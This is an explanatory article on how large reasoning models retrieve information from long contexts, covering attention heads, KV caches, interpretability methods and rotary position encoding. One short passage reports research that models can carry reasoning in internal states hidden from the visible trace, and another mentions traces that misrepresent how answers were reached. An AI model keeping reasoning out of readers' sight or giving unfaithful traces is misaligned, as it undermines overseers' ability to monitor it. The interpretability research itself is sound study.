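# How Large Reasoning Models Process Long Contexts: Findings from Mechanistic Interpretability

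## What a reasoning model is and how its internals are studied

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were early examples, and the leading models of late 2026 work the same way. The reasoning text, called the trace or chain of thought, can run to many thousands of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. As the trace grows, the model has to draw on what it wrote earlier as well as the user's question and any documents or code that came with it. The model's context is everything it can read at a given moment, which is the prompt and the trace so far.

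Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a model does by studying its internal parts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, describes the aim as reverse-engineering models into components that people can understand. This work requires access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Outside researchers therefore mostly study open models, which anyone can download, and have little to report about the internals of commercial ones.

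### How a model produces a token

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of typically some thousands of numbers. In every layer an attention block and then a feed-forward block read this vector and add something to it. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with x for the vector as it enters a layer:

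x′ = x + attention(x)
x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, a researcher can split the final prediction into the contributions of individual parts of the model, and much of the field relies on this property. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

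The feed-forward block processes each position separately. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so a model relies on attention heads whenever it uses something from earlier in its context. Each layer contains many heads that work in parallel, and a large model has hundreds or thousands in total.

For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors. The query encodes what sort of earlier token would be relevant. The key encodes what a token can be matched on, and the value is what the head copies if there is a match. The head compares the query of the current token with the key of every token up to and including that one. With q for the query, kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of token i, and d for the number of entries in each vector (the head dimension), the attention weights and the output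 are:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)
output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The first line is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dot products of vectors with more dimensions tend to be larger, and dividing by √d keeps them from putting nearly all the weight on a single token.

In the three-token text "Anna 7 Anna", a list of names and locker numbers has begun to repeat, so the sensible next token is "7". Suppose a head in an earlier layer has added to the vector at "7" the information that "Anna" comes just before it. A later head at the second "Anna" can then match on that information. To keep the arithmetic short, we use invented numbers, with d = 4, the query (2, 0, 2, 0), and the three keys (1, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0).

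| Token | q·k | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first "Anna" | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| "7" | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |
| second "Anna" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |

If the values are (10, 0, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10, 0), the output is (1.14, 8.44, 0.42, 0), which is mostly the value of "7". A fourth matrix converts this output back to the size of the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream. The other two tokens still receive some weight, although neither is useful here, because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero.

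### Reading the prompt and writing the trace

A model handles a request in two phases. It first processes all positions in the prompt in parallel. It then generates its response one token at a time, with a separate pass through all the layers for each new token.

A head can only use information from the current token and earlier ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same however much text follows. The software therefore stores them in the KV cache. For each new token, the model computes one new query, key and value per head, compares the query with all the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. A model with 32 layers, each storing 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token, adds 65,536 numbers to the cache for every token. At two bytes per number, a context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 13 gigabytes.

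Once the model has written a token, that token's keys and values are in the cache, and later tokens can attend to it just as they attend to tokens in the prompt. The trace therefore becomes part of the context, which is much of the reason for writing one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, recounts theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal on this limit. Under standard assumptions, a transformer that answers at once cannot solve certain problems in which the number of sequential steps grows with the input, such as deciding whether two points in a large network are connected. If the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, the number of steps available grows with the length of the text it writes.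 Pan and colleagues describe the written steps as a form of external memory.

This memory may hold more than the words. Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced the reasoning text with rows of dots and found that models could still solve some complex tasks. Bharadwaj later found the missing steps encoded in the deeper layers at the positions of the placeholders. Later tokens might therefore draw on both the visible text of a trace and the internal states in the cache, so someone who reads only the text may miss part of what the model carries forward.

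### Training, and the length of contexts and traces

Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then usually train it in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples that contain both reasoning and an answer. In the second, reinforcement learning, it attempts problems with checkable answers, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. An automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the text of successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to it.

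The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces this recipe to DeepSeek's work on R1. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning without prior examples was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages, and that a preliminary round of supervised training fixed these problems. Researchers still dispute what reinforcement learning changes inside the model. The survey reports that reasoning models appear to use about as many of their layers for each token as the models they came from, and concludes that the improvement comes from longer contexts rather than deeper computation per token. This is plausible given the theory above, but it rests on little evidence so far, mainly two studies from 2025, one of them a workshop paper by two of the survey's authors.

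Current models can take in very long contexts. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, the company's latest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, have a limit of a million tokens for the prompt and response combined. A single response can contain up to 128,000 tokens, including both the trace and the answer. OpenAI's model page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists nearly the same limits, with a context of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output.

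A trace can therefore reach 100,000 tokens or more in one response, and traces can accumulate over several responses. Anthropic's older models dropped the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. Most of its recent ones keep it by default, so during a long task with many tool calls, the model also reads its previous traces. When the conversation nears the context limit, developers can have the system replace earlier parts, including the model's reasoning, with a summary from which the model continues.

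Figures for the length of traces in practice are harder to find. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that on trivial problems reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary ones, for little gain. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in its index of coding agents while using the fewest tokens of any agent in it, so a stronger model does not necessarily write more. The firm also lists a total of 110 million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 over all the tests in its main index, but this total does not show how long a typical trace is.

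### Finding out what a component does

Researchers use a small set of methods to link a model's internal parts to its behaviour. A slightly longer version of the locker list, "Anna 7, Ben 4, Anna", can illustrate them. The model correctly continues this prompt with "7", and a researcher suspects that one head fetches the number.

The most obvious method is to look at the head's attention weights. If the head puts most of its weight on "7" when it processes the last "Anna", it is a good candidate. But this is only a correlation, because the value the head copies might contain nothing that affects the answer.

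Ablation means switching the component off. The researcher sets the head's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and runs the model again. If the probability of "7" falls sharply, that is causal evidence that the head was necessary for the answer on this prompt. Ablation can miss an important head if another head compensates for its loss. It can also overstate a head's importance, because a zero may be so unlike the head's normal output that it disrupts the model for unrelated reasons.

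Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, "Anna 9, Ben 4, Anna", saves the head's output, and inserts it into the run on the original prompt. The two prompts differ in a single token, so if the answer changes from "7" to "9", the head's output must be carrying Anna's number. This too shows cause. Repeating the procedure layer by layer reveals where in the network the number first reaches the last position. Zhang and colleagues write the effect of any such intervention, ablation included, as

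F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where F is the model's score for a given token, o the original state of the component and õ the state that the researcher puts in its place.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on internal states. In the example, they would collect the residual stream at the last position for thousands of different lists and train the probe to predict Anna's number from it. High accuracy shows that the information is present there, but not that the model uses it, since a network may carry information that has no effect on its output. Probing gives only correlational evidence, so showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. Pan and colleagues list the move from correlational evidence to causal tests as one of the field's main tasks.

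Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal states. To build the vector, a researcher averages the states over lists in which Anna has 9 and subtracts the average over lists in which Anna has 7. The researcher then multiplies the vector by a strength α and adds it to the states while the model runs on the original prompt. If the answer shifts towards "9", the vector caused the change. This does not establish that the model uses the same direction without steering, and the evidence for that weakens as α grows, because the states move further from those the model normally produces.

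With enough such tests, researchers can assemble a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. They usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning that it should still produce the right output after they ablate or patch everything outside it. Circuit analysis takes a lot of compute because the number of tests rises with the number of components. Sparse autoencoders, which split internal states into more readable features, also take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the field has no standard benchmark for methods that locate components, so when two studies name different heads for the same task, researchers often have no agreed way to tell which is right.

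### The needle-in-a-haystack test

To study retrieval from a long context, researchers need a task in which they know exactly which tokens matter, such as the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester inserts a short fact, such as "Anna's locker number is 7", into a long text on other subjects and asks the model for Anna's locker number. The tester varies the length of the text and the position of the fact, and records how often the model answers correctly for each combination. Harder versions include several facts, add misleading ones such as Ben's locker number, or use a question that shares few words with the fact.

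The test suits interpretability work because the location of the answer is known. A researcher can measure how much attention weight each head puts on the answer's tokens, ablate the heads that put the most there, and check whether the model still finds the fact. The test is much less suited to measuring how well a model handles long texts in general. The basic version requires a single lookup, often made easier by words that match the question, whereas a reasoning model may need to find a dozen related passages and combine them. A model can therefore score well and still use the same context poorly in real work. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls context rot.

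### What the two surveys of reasoning cover

Two surveys from 2026 cover much of what researchers know about the internals of reasoning. The one by Hu and colleagues, presented in July at the main conference on computational linguistics, deals specifically with reasoning models. It divides the research into three parts. The part on training compares supervised learning with reinforcement learning and describes what happens during the latter. The part on reasoning covers the structure of traces, behaviours such as backtracking and self-checking, and the internal representations behind them. The part on failures covers invented facts, traces that misrepresent how the model reached its answer, excessive reasoning and unsafe behaviour.

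*Opening the Black Box* covers a wider subject, multi-step reasoning in language models of any kind. Pan and colleagues ask seven questions. Three are about reasoning that happens within the layers without being written out: how it works, how models acquire it in training, and how often they take shortcuts instead. The other four are about written reasoning: which tasks it helps with, how it changes the internal computation, why it improves results, and whether it truthfully explains the model's answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Liangming Pan is an author of both surveys, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

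Both have limits that matter for long contexts. Hu and colleagues exclude models that generate text by diffusion, models that reason in continuous vectors instead of words, and looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token. These designs are no longer just experiments. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Thinking Machines had released a looped transformer, Inkling 2 Mini, with open weights. Hu and colleagues don't list hybrid models, in which some layers keep only a fixed-size memory of the past, as an exclusion, but their survey's restriction to traditional architectures seems to rule them out too. Pan and colleagues also cover only text-based transformers.

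Neither survey has a section on how models retrieve information from long contexts. That question has a separate literature, much of it on ordinary language models that read a long prompt and give a short answer. A reasoning model has to do the same kind of lookup thousands of times, in a context that it partly writes itself. Explaining how it does this requires both the research the surveys cover and the research on retrieval.

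## Attention heads that retrieve text from a long context

An induction head continues repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Given "Anna 7, Ben 4, Anna", it supplies the "7". This is the simplest lookup circuit researchers have found in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) showed that the circuit needs two heads in different layers, as in the earlier locker example. In an early layer, a previous-token head records at "7" that "Anna" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head matches the last "Anna" with that record and copies the "7".

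One layer would not be enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that "7" and the last "Anna" have nothing in common at the start, so the induction head cannot match them until an earlier head has moved some information. Olsson and colleagues found a variant in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in which the first head copies the position of the earlier "Anna" to the last one, and the induction head then attends to the position right after the earlier "Anna".

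Researchers can find induction heads by showing a model a random sequence twice. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) defines a head's induction score as the average attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed its first occurrence, and counts heads that score above 0.3. With sequences of 128 tokens, ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads. Models with a separate copying module had 4 and copied better, so the module seems to do most of the copying that induction heads do in ordinary models.

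In ordinary prose, induction takes up little of a model's attention. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B on 100 passages from novels, each 2,048 tokens long. A token that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times the usual attention for its distance, and one that followed a two-token match received 3.8 times the usual amount. But attention to the token after the current token's last occurrence made up only 1.7% of the total, excluding attention sinks (tokens, such as the first in a text, that receive a lot of attention but carry little content).

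### Retrieval heads and the retrieval score

An induction head depends on repetition, but a model answering a question about a long document has to find the relevant text wherever it is. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that do this and named them retrieval heads.

They ran needle-in-a-haystack tests and checked each head every time the model wrote a token of its answer. A head copies a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model then writes that same token. With k for the set of tokens in the needle and g for the set of tokens that the head copied:

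retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

Suppose the needle is "Anna has locker number seven", with one token per word, and the model repeats it in full. One head might behave like this:

| Token the model writes | Where the head's largest weight falls | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | "Anna" in the needle | yes |
| has | first token of the prompt | no |
| locker | "locker" in the needle | yes |
| number | "locker" in the needle | no |
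| seven | "seven" in the needle | yes |

The head copied three of the five tokens, so its score is 0.6. The score depends only on which token in the context gets the largest attention weight, so a largest weight of 0.05 counts as much as one of 0.9. The score also doesn't separate retrieval heads from induction heads very well. Only the first token, "Anna", requires a search guided by the question. Once the model has written it, a pure induction head could copy the other four and score 0.8.

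Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, which combined three needles, 20 context lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was at least 0.1. A head that scored 0.6 in a quarter of the tests and zero in the rest would average 0.15 and so qualify.

The models tested came from four families, and most had 6 to 34 billion parameters. Between 3% and 6% of heads passed the threshold, although the paper's summary puts the share at under 5%. Between 45% and 73% never copied anything. Further training hardly changed which heads did the copying. Head scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in its chat or long-context versions. Llama-2-7B could originally read about 4,000 tokens, and a version trained further to read 80,000 used the same heads. Retrieval heads therefore seem to develop while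 a model learns from fairly short texts. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports that they also form under a wide range of settings for RoPE, the usual method of encoding position.

The causal evidence comes from masking, a form of ablation. When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. In one test, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With a few retrieval heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With more masked, the model gave a fluent but made-up answer, such as going to the beach. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1%, while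 masking random heads had no significant effect. Masking retrieval heads also lowered performance when the model wrote out its reasoning, but made little difference when it answered directly from knowledge learned in training.

Later work has repeated the basic result on other tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested whether a Gemma model could retrieve the record at a given place in a list. Accuracy was 44.7% with 8 selected heads masked, compared with 87.9% with 8 random heads masked. These experiments show that the heads are necessary for the tasks, but not that they are sufficient, since a retrieval head still depends on other parts of the model to prepare its queries and keys.

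### Retrieval without copying

Suppose the context includes the sentence "Anna's locker is the one after number 6", and the model is asked for her locker number. The answer is "7", but there is no "7" in the context to copy, so a head that retrieved this sentence would get a retrieval score of zero. The score also misses paraphrase, because the model's words then differ from those in the context.

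Heads that carry meaning seem to differ from heads that copy words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) tested models on translating ten-word lists into English and on copying text word for word. Ablating what the paper calls concept induction heads damaged translation, and ablating token induction heads damaged exact copying.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, proposed a score that doesn't depend on copying. It measures how much attention the tokens of the question give to the passages that contain the evidence. With q for the set of question tokens, E for the evidence tokens and aᵢⱼ for the attention weight from token i to token j:

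query-focused score = (1/|q|) Σᵢ∈q Σⱼ∈E aᵢⱼ

If a question has two tokens, with 0.3 and 0.5 of their attention on the evidence, the score is the average, 0.4. To compute it, the researchers need to know which passages are relevant, but the model doesn't have to write an answer. They averaged the score over 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by the query-focused score were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads did much less harm. The copying score therefore misses heads that the model needs even for a copying task.

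The new method changed both the score and the test data. To separate the effects of these changes, Zhang and colleagues used the attention of 16 heads to rank passages from chat histories and measured recall, the percentage of relevant passages ranked near the top.

| How they chose the 16 heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| copying score, needle tests | 81.5 | 70.7 |
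| query-focused score, needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| query-focused score, Natural Questions benchmark | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| query-focused score, chat histories | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The new score accounts for most of the improvement in Qwen. Using realistic questions from another benchmark added only half a point in either model. The further gain from using chat histories may be partly due to their similarity to the test, although the researchers kept the 70 selection questions out of the test.

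It is less clear whether these heads can find a paraphrase far back in the context. Oskin placed an item among three similar decoys and asked about it either by name or by a description that shared no content words with it. Descriptions worked at least 90% of the time from 1,000 tokens away, but at most 16% of the time from 32,000 or 128,000 tokens away in every model, including one with 70 billion parameters. Questions that used the exact word still worked about 90% of the time at 32,000 tokens in Mistral-7B. Questions about real chats often share words with the evidence, so the recall figures above don't establish whether these heads can find distant paraphrases.

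### How the active heads change from token to token

In the long-context version of Llama-2-7B, Wu and colleagues found that 12 heads copied something in every test, but weaker heads took part only for certain tokens and contexts. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that a fixed small set of heads explains long-context retrieval, because the same heads should then take part whenever a model retrieves something.

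Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, examined retrieval heads in five models token by token. The needle, text hidden in the context, gave a random identifier as "the magic word", so no model could know it from training. They called a head active at a step if it copied the token the model wrote at that step. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a time, and 238 of its 1,024 heads were active at least once. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 20 and 415 of 1,152.

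Lin and colleagues compared sets of heads using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. For Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was 0.28 between the active heads at one step and the next, and 0.35 between the active heads and the 20 best heads on average. It fell to 0.12 when the active heads were compared with the 100 best heads. They conclude that the active heads do not simply rotate within a somewhat larger fixed pool.

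The reported Jaccard similarities, however, suggest that for copying a needle, a fixed list of about a tenth of all heads includes nearly all the active ones, though only a changing part of the list is active at any moment. Jaccard similarity is low whenever one set is much larger than the other. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, it can't exceed 0.13 even if every active head is on the list. The reported 0.1236 means that, on average, at least 12.4 of the 13 active heads were among the top 100. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives 18 of 20.

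Lin and colleagues also tested whether other heads could replace the active ones. At each step they ran the model, masked the heads that were active, and ran the step again. Llama-3.1-8B failed almost completely, but did much better when they masked the same number of heads from the fixed list or at random. In contexts of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as they masked up to 20 active heads, even though some heads from the fixed list became active in response. This comparison favours the step-by-step method, because that method selects exactly the heads that have just found the right token.

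The same pattern held when heads were scored by their attention to the relevant facts in HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The practical benefit was smaller. When five heads were used to select which parts of the context the model could see, choosing the heads afresh at each step raised Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score from 0.51 to 0.56 but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.54 to 0.50. The difference was under 0.02 in the other three models.

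### Training retrieval heads and changing their width

If retrieval heads limit how well a model uses long contexts, strengthening them should help. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) masked the retrieval heads in a copy of a model and had both the original and the copy respond to the same user requests. They then trained the original to prefer its own responses to the copy's. The requests and responses were short, averaging 64 and 495 tokens respectively.

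On HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks, Llama-3.1-8B's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7. When the model was instead trained against a copy with the same number of other heads masked, it scored 47.2, so about two thirds of the gain depended on which heads were masked. The largest relative gain, 70%, was in writing answers with citations, where the score was low to begin with and rose from 3.1 to 5.3. The retrieval scores of the targeted heads rose by an average of 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the other heads.

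Qwen3-8B gained less, from 44.7 to 45.6, and did slightly better when random heads were masked instead. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to Qwen spreading retrieval over more heads, so the remaining ones can compensate. They saw a similar trend across four models, but that is a small sample for this conclusion. Their gains on the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think were also small. They note that the needle test used to detect retrieval heads is designed for models that answer immediately, while a reasoning model writes a trace first. The standard score may therefore pick out the wrong heads in reasoning models, which write the longest contexts.

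The share of heads that retrieve also depends on the model's design. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained models that differed only in how they divided the same attention parameters into heads. In the 3-billion-parameter version, each full-attention layer had 32 heads of dimension 128, 16 of dimension 256 or 8 of dimension 512. Computation and KV cache size stayed the same. They trained every model first on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of 262,144.

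Models with fewer, wider heads had higher average scores on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic and question-answering tasks, across context lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. From narrowest to widest heads, the 3-billion-parameter models scored 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9, but each had only one run, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The 0.6-billion-parameter models averaged 31.3, 35.5 and 41.2 over three runs each, though individual runs overlapped. Using fewer, wider heads did not reduce performance on short tasks.

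The smaller models had a similar number of retrieval heads at all three widths, averaging 7.0, 8.3 and 6.3. But the total number of heads in the full-attention layers fell from 96 to 48 to 24, so the share that were retrieval heads rose from 7% to 17% to 26%. A figure such as "under 5%" therefore applies to particular models, not to transformers in general. Most of the retrieval heads were present before the long-context training, consistent with what Wu and colleagues had found.

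Wider heads seem to help mainly with matching queries to keys. Widening only the queries and keys to 512 gave a score of 37.8, while widening only the values gave 31.3, the same as the narrow model. When Tokui and colleagues froze the attention matrices during long-context training, the widest model still gained 7.4 points while the narrowest gained nothing, so training those matrices on long texts does not account for all of the advantage. They suggest that other parts of the model adapt better when the heads are wide.

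### Local heads and the KV cache

Wu and colleagues suggested that if only about 5% of heads retrieve text, software could delete most of the KV cache for the other 95%. *DuoAttention*, by Xiao and colleagues (2024), takes this approach. It keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens for retrieval heads, but only those of recent tokens and the attention sinks for the other heads, called streaming heads.

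The sinks have to stay because softmax weights always sum to one. Even when no token is useful to a head, its attention has to go somewhere, and attention to a sink token has little effect on the output. In Oskin's recordings, 60% of all attention went to sinks. In the layers tested, spreading that attention over the 64 most recent tokens did more damage than switching the head off.

In practice, far more than 5% of heads need their full cache. *PRISM* (2026) reports that *DuoAttention* classes about 25% of heads as retrieval heads in models where every head has its own keys and values, and about 50% in models where groups of heads share them. At 50%, the 13-gigabyte cache from the earlier example would shrink to a little under 7 gigabytes. "Retrieval head" has a broader meaning here, which includes heads that depend on distant text without copying it.

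Few heads are purely local. Of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, Oskin classed 191 as almost entirely local, attending to the nearest 64 tokens, and 674 as mixing local and distant attention. These classes are based only on where the attention went, and some of the distant attention went to commas and articles that probably carried nothing useful. The recordings can't show how many heads would work just as well without their distant cache.

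Reasoning models' caches are harder to compress. *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (Du, Jiang et al., 2025) compared an ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B with one trained to reason. With a full cache, the two did about equally well on Python programming tasks. When *DuoAttention* compressed the cache, the ordinary version's performance stayed fairly stable, but the reasoning version's got much worse. Its reasoning traces often wandered until they reached the length limit without a solution, even on problems it could solve with the full cache.

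Du and colleagues therefore chose heads by their effect on reasoning itself. They gave each set of shared keys and values a gate α between 0 and 1:

output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × local attention

They froze the model's weights and trained the gates by reinforcement learning on 3,000 mathematics problems the model could already solve. Correct answers earned a reward, and a penalty pushed the gates towards zero. Gates that stayed high marked the heads that needed the full cache. The software then kept the full cache for those heads and only the sinks and recent tokens for the rest.

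On three reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, this cut the cache by 20% to 60%, depending on the model and task, with almost no loss of accuracy, so 40% to 80% of the cache had to stay. That is much more than the 5% of heads that copy needles, partly because heads in a group share a cache, and keeping it for one head keeps it for the whole group. But in two of the models each group has four heads, so 5% of heads would account for at most 20% of the cache, even if each retrieval head were in a different group. Heads that copy needles therefore account for a small part of what these models need from their earlier text.

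## How position information shapes retrieval

The attention score q·k, as defined earlier, depends only on what the two tokens contain. This suits a retrieval head, which has to find relevant text anywhere in the context, but not the previous-token head in the induction circuit, which has to find the token one place back regardless of its content. Most models therefore build position into the queries and keys, and how they do this affects what a head can find in a long context.

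### Rotary position embedding

The usual method, rotary position embedding or RoPE, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers. It treats each pair as an arrow on a plane and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two angles affects the dot product, so the score depends on the distance m between the tokens. For a pair that turns by ω radians per token, with (q₁, q₂) from the query and (k₁, k₂) from the key:

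score(m) = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos(mω) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin(mω)

The head adds up the scores of all its pairs. If it has h pairs, numbered from 0, pair n turns at the speed

ωₙ = B^(−n/h)

where the base B is a constant that the developer chooses. Pair 0 always turns by one radian per token, and a larger base slows down all the others.

If the query and the key are both (1, 0), the score is simply cos(mω). A fast and a slow pair then behave like this:

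| Distance in tokens | Fast pair (ω = 1) | Slow pair (ω = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1,001 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The fast pair separates neighbouring tokens sharply, but its scores repeat about every six tokens. A previous-token head can combine several fast pairs whose scores all peak at a distance of one and rarely peak together anywhere else. The slow pair's score changes so gradually that it can't separate neighbours, but a matching key still scores well hundreds of tokens away, which is useful for matching by meaning. Real models cover a much wider range of speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) calculates that with Llama 3's base of 500,000, the fastest pair makes over 5,215 full turns in a context of 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a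 turn.

### Positional and symbolic heads

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, tested whether heads divide up the speeds in this way. They call a head positional if its attention stays at the same places when tokens trade places, and symbolic if its attention moves with the tokens. They prove that a head can be both on the same input only if it spreads its attention evenly.

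Researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a list of 256 people and their favourite colours, then swapped parts of it. Heads in early layers were mostly positional, attending to tokens by where they sit, and heads in late layers were mostly symbolic, attending to tokens by what they contain. Within a head, the pairs of dimensions that rotary position encoding rotates slowly behaved symbolically, and those it rotates moderately fast behaved positionally. The fastest pairs scored high on both measures, so their attention was nearly uniform. A head with no explicit position encoding (NoPE) is symbolic by construction, though a NoPE model can still infer something about order because each token attends only to earlier ones.

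If retrieval depends on matching by meaning, retrieval heads should rely on slow pairs. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram tested this on OLMo-2-7B by zeroing some of the 128 dimensions in each of the 30 strongest retrieval heads. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions reduced accuracy on a 4,096-token needle test from 100% to 88.5%. Zeroing the 32 slowest reduced it to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions only reduced it to 98%. Zeroing the 16 fastest had no effect, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers.

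Losing slow dimensions lowered recall in all five models that Bayram tested this way. In OLMo the damage was mostly limited to retrieval, since perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose by only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B perplexity rose by 10%, so that model also uses its slow dimensions for more than retrieval.

Retrieval heads form under a wide range of RoPE settings. Bayram counted 42 in LLaMA-2-7B, which uses a RoPE base of 10,000, and 59 in Qwen2.5-7B, which uses a base of 1,000,000. The models also differ in training data and architecture, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the base.

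Slow pairs can encode position as well as meaning. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, point out that a slow pair's score also changes with distance, only more gradually than a fast pair's. They argue that training favours the speeds that fit the distances at which useful information lies. A pair rotating at speed ω can rank distances unambiguously up to π/ω, where it has made half a turn. If the useful information lies up to W tokens back, the best speed is π/W, because a faster pair gives the same score at different distances within that range and a slower one separates positions less clearly.

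They trained a small network on sequences of 4,096 tokens, divided into blocks whose tokens shared a hidden value. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the average speed the network used fell inversely with block length, with a constant of 3.02, close to π. Bayram's results fit both this account and the simpler one, since both predict that distant retrieval uses slow pairs.

### How RoPE fails in long contexts

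Wu, Du and Peng describe two failures. In the first, semantic reversal, changing only the distance reverses which of two keys scores higher with a query. Suppose key A matches the query through the fast pair in the table, and key B matches it half as strongly through the slow pair. At a distance of 1,000 tokens, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.27. At 1,001 tokens, A scores −0.39 and B still scores 0.27, so the head gives B more attention.

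In positional insensitivity, moving a token by one place changes its score too little to distinguish it from its neighbour, as with the slow pair at 1,000 and 1,001 tokens. Wu, Du and Peng measure this with

response(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / U

where S(m) is the head's full score at distance m and U is the combined size of the coefficients of all its pairs. They measure reversal as the proportion of distances in the context at which the order of two keys flips.

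Both failures depend on how much of the score comes from fast pairs. A larger share makes neighbours easier to tell apart but causes more reversals. As the context grows, pairs that made only a fraction of a turn come to make many turns, so less of the score stays steady. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, there is a context length beyond which at least one of the failures affects a given difference between two keys' scores.

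An earlier paper, *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It proves that as the context grows, the probability of a reversal approaches 50% and RoPE stops favouring nearby tokens. A larger base makes tokens easier to distinguish but positions harder. The proofs in both papers concern the scores of single heads. A model could in principle divide the work among many heads and layers, but Du, Harris and colleagues report that this was not enough in their experiments. The two papers are not independent, since Yufeng Du and Hao Peng worked on both.

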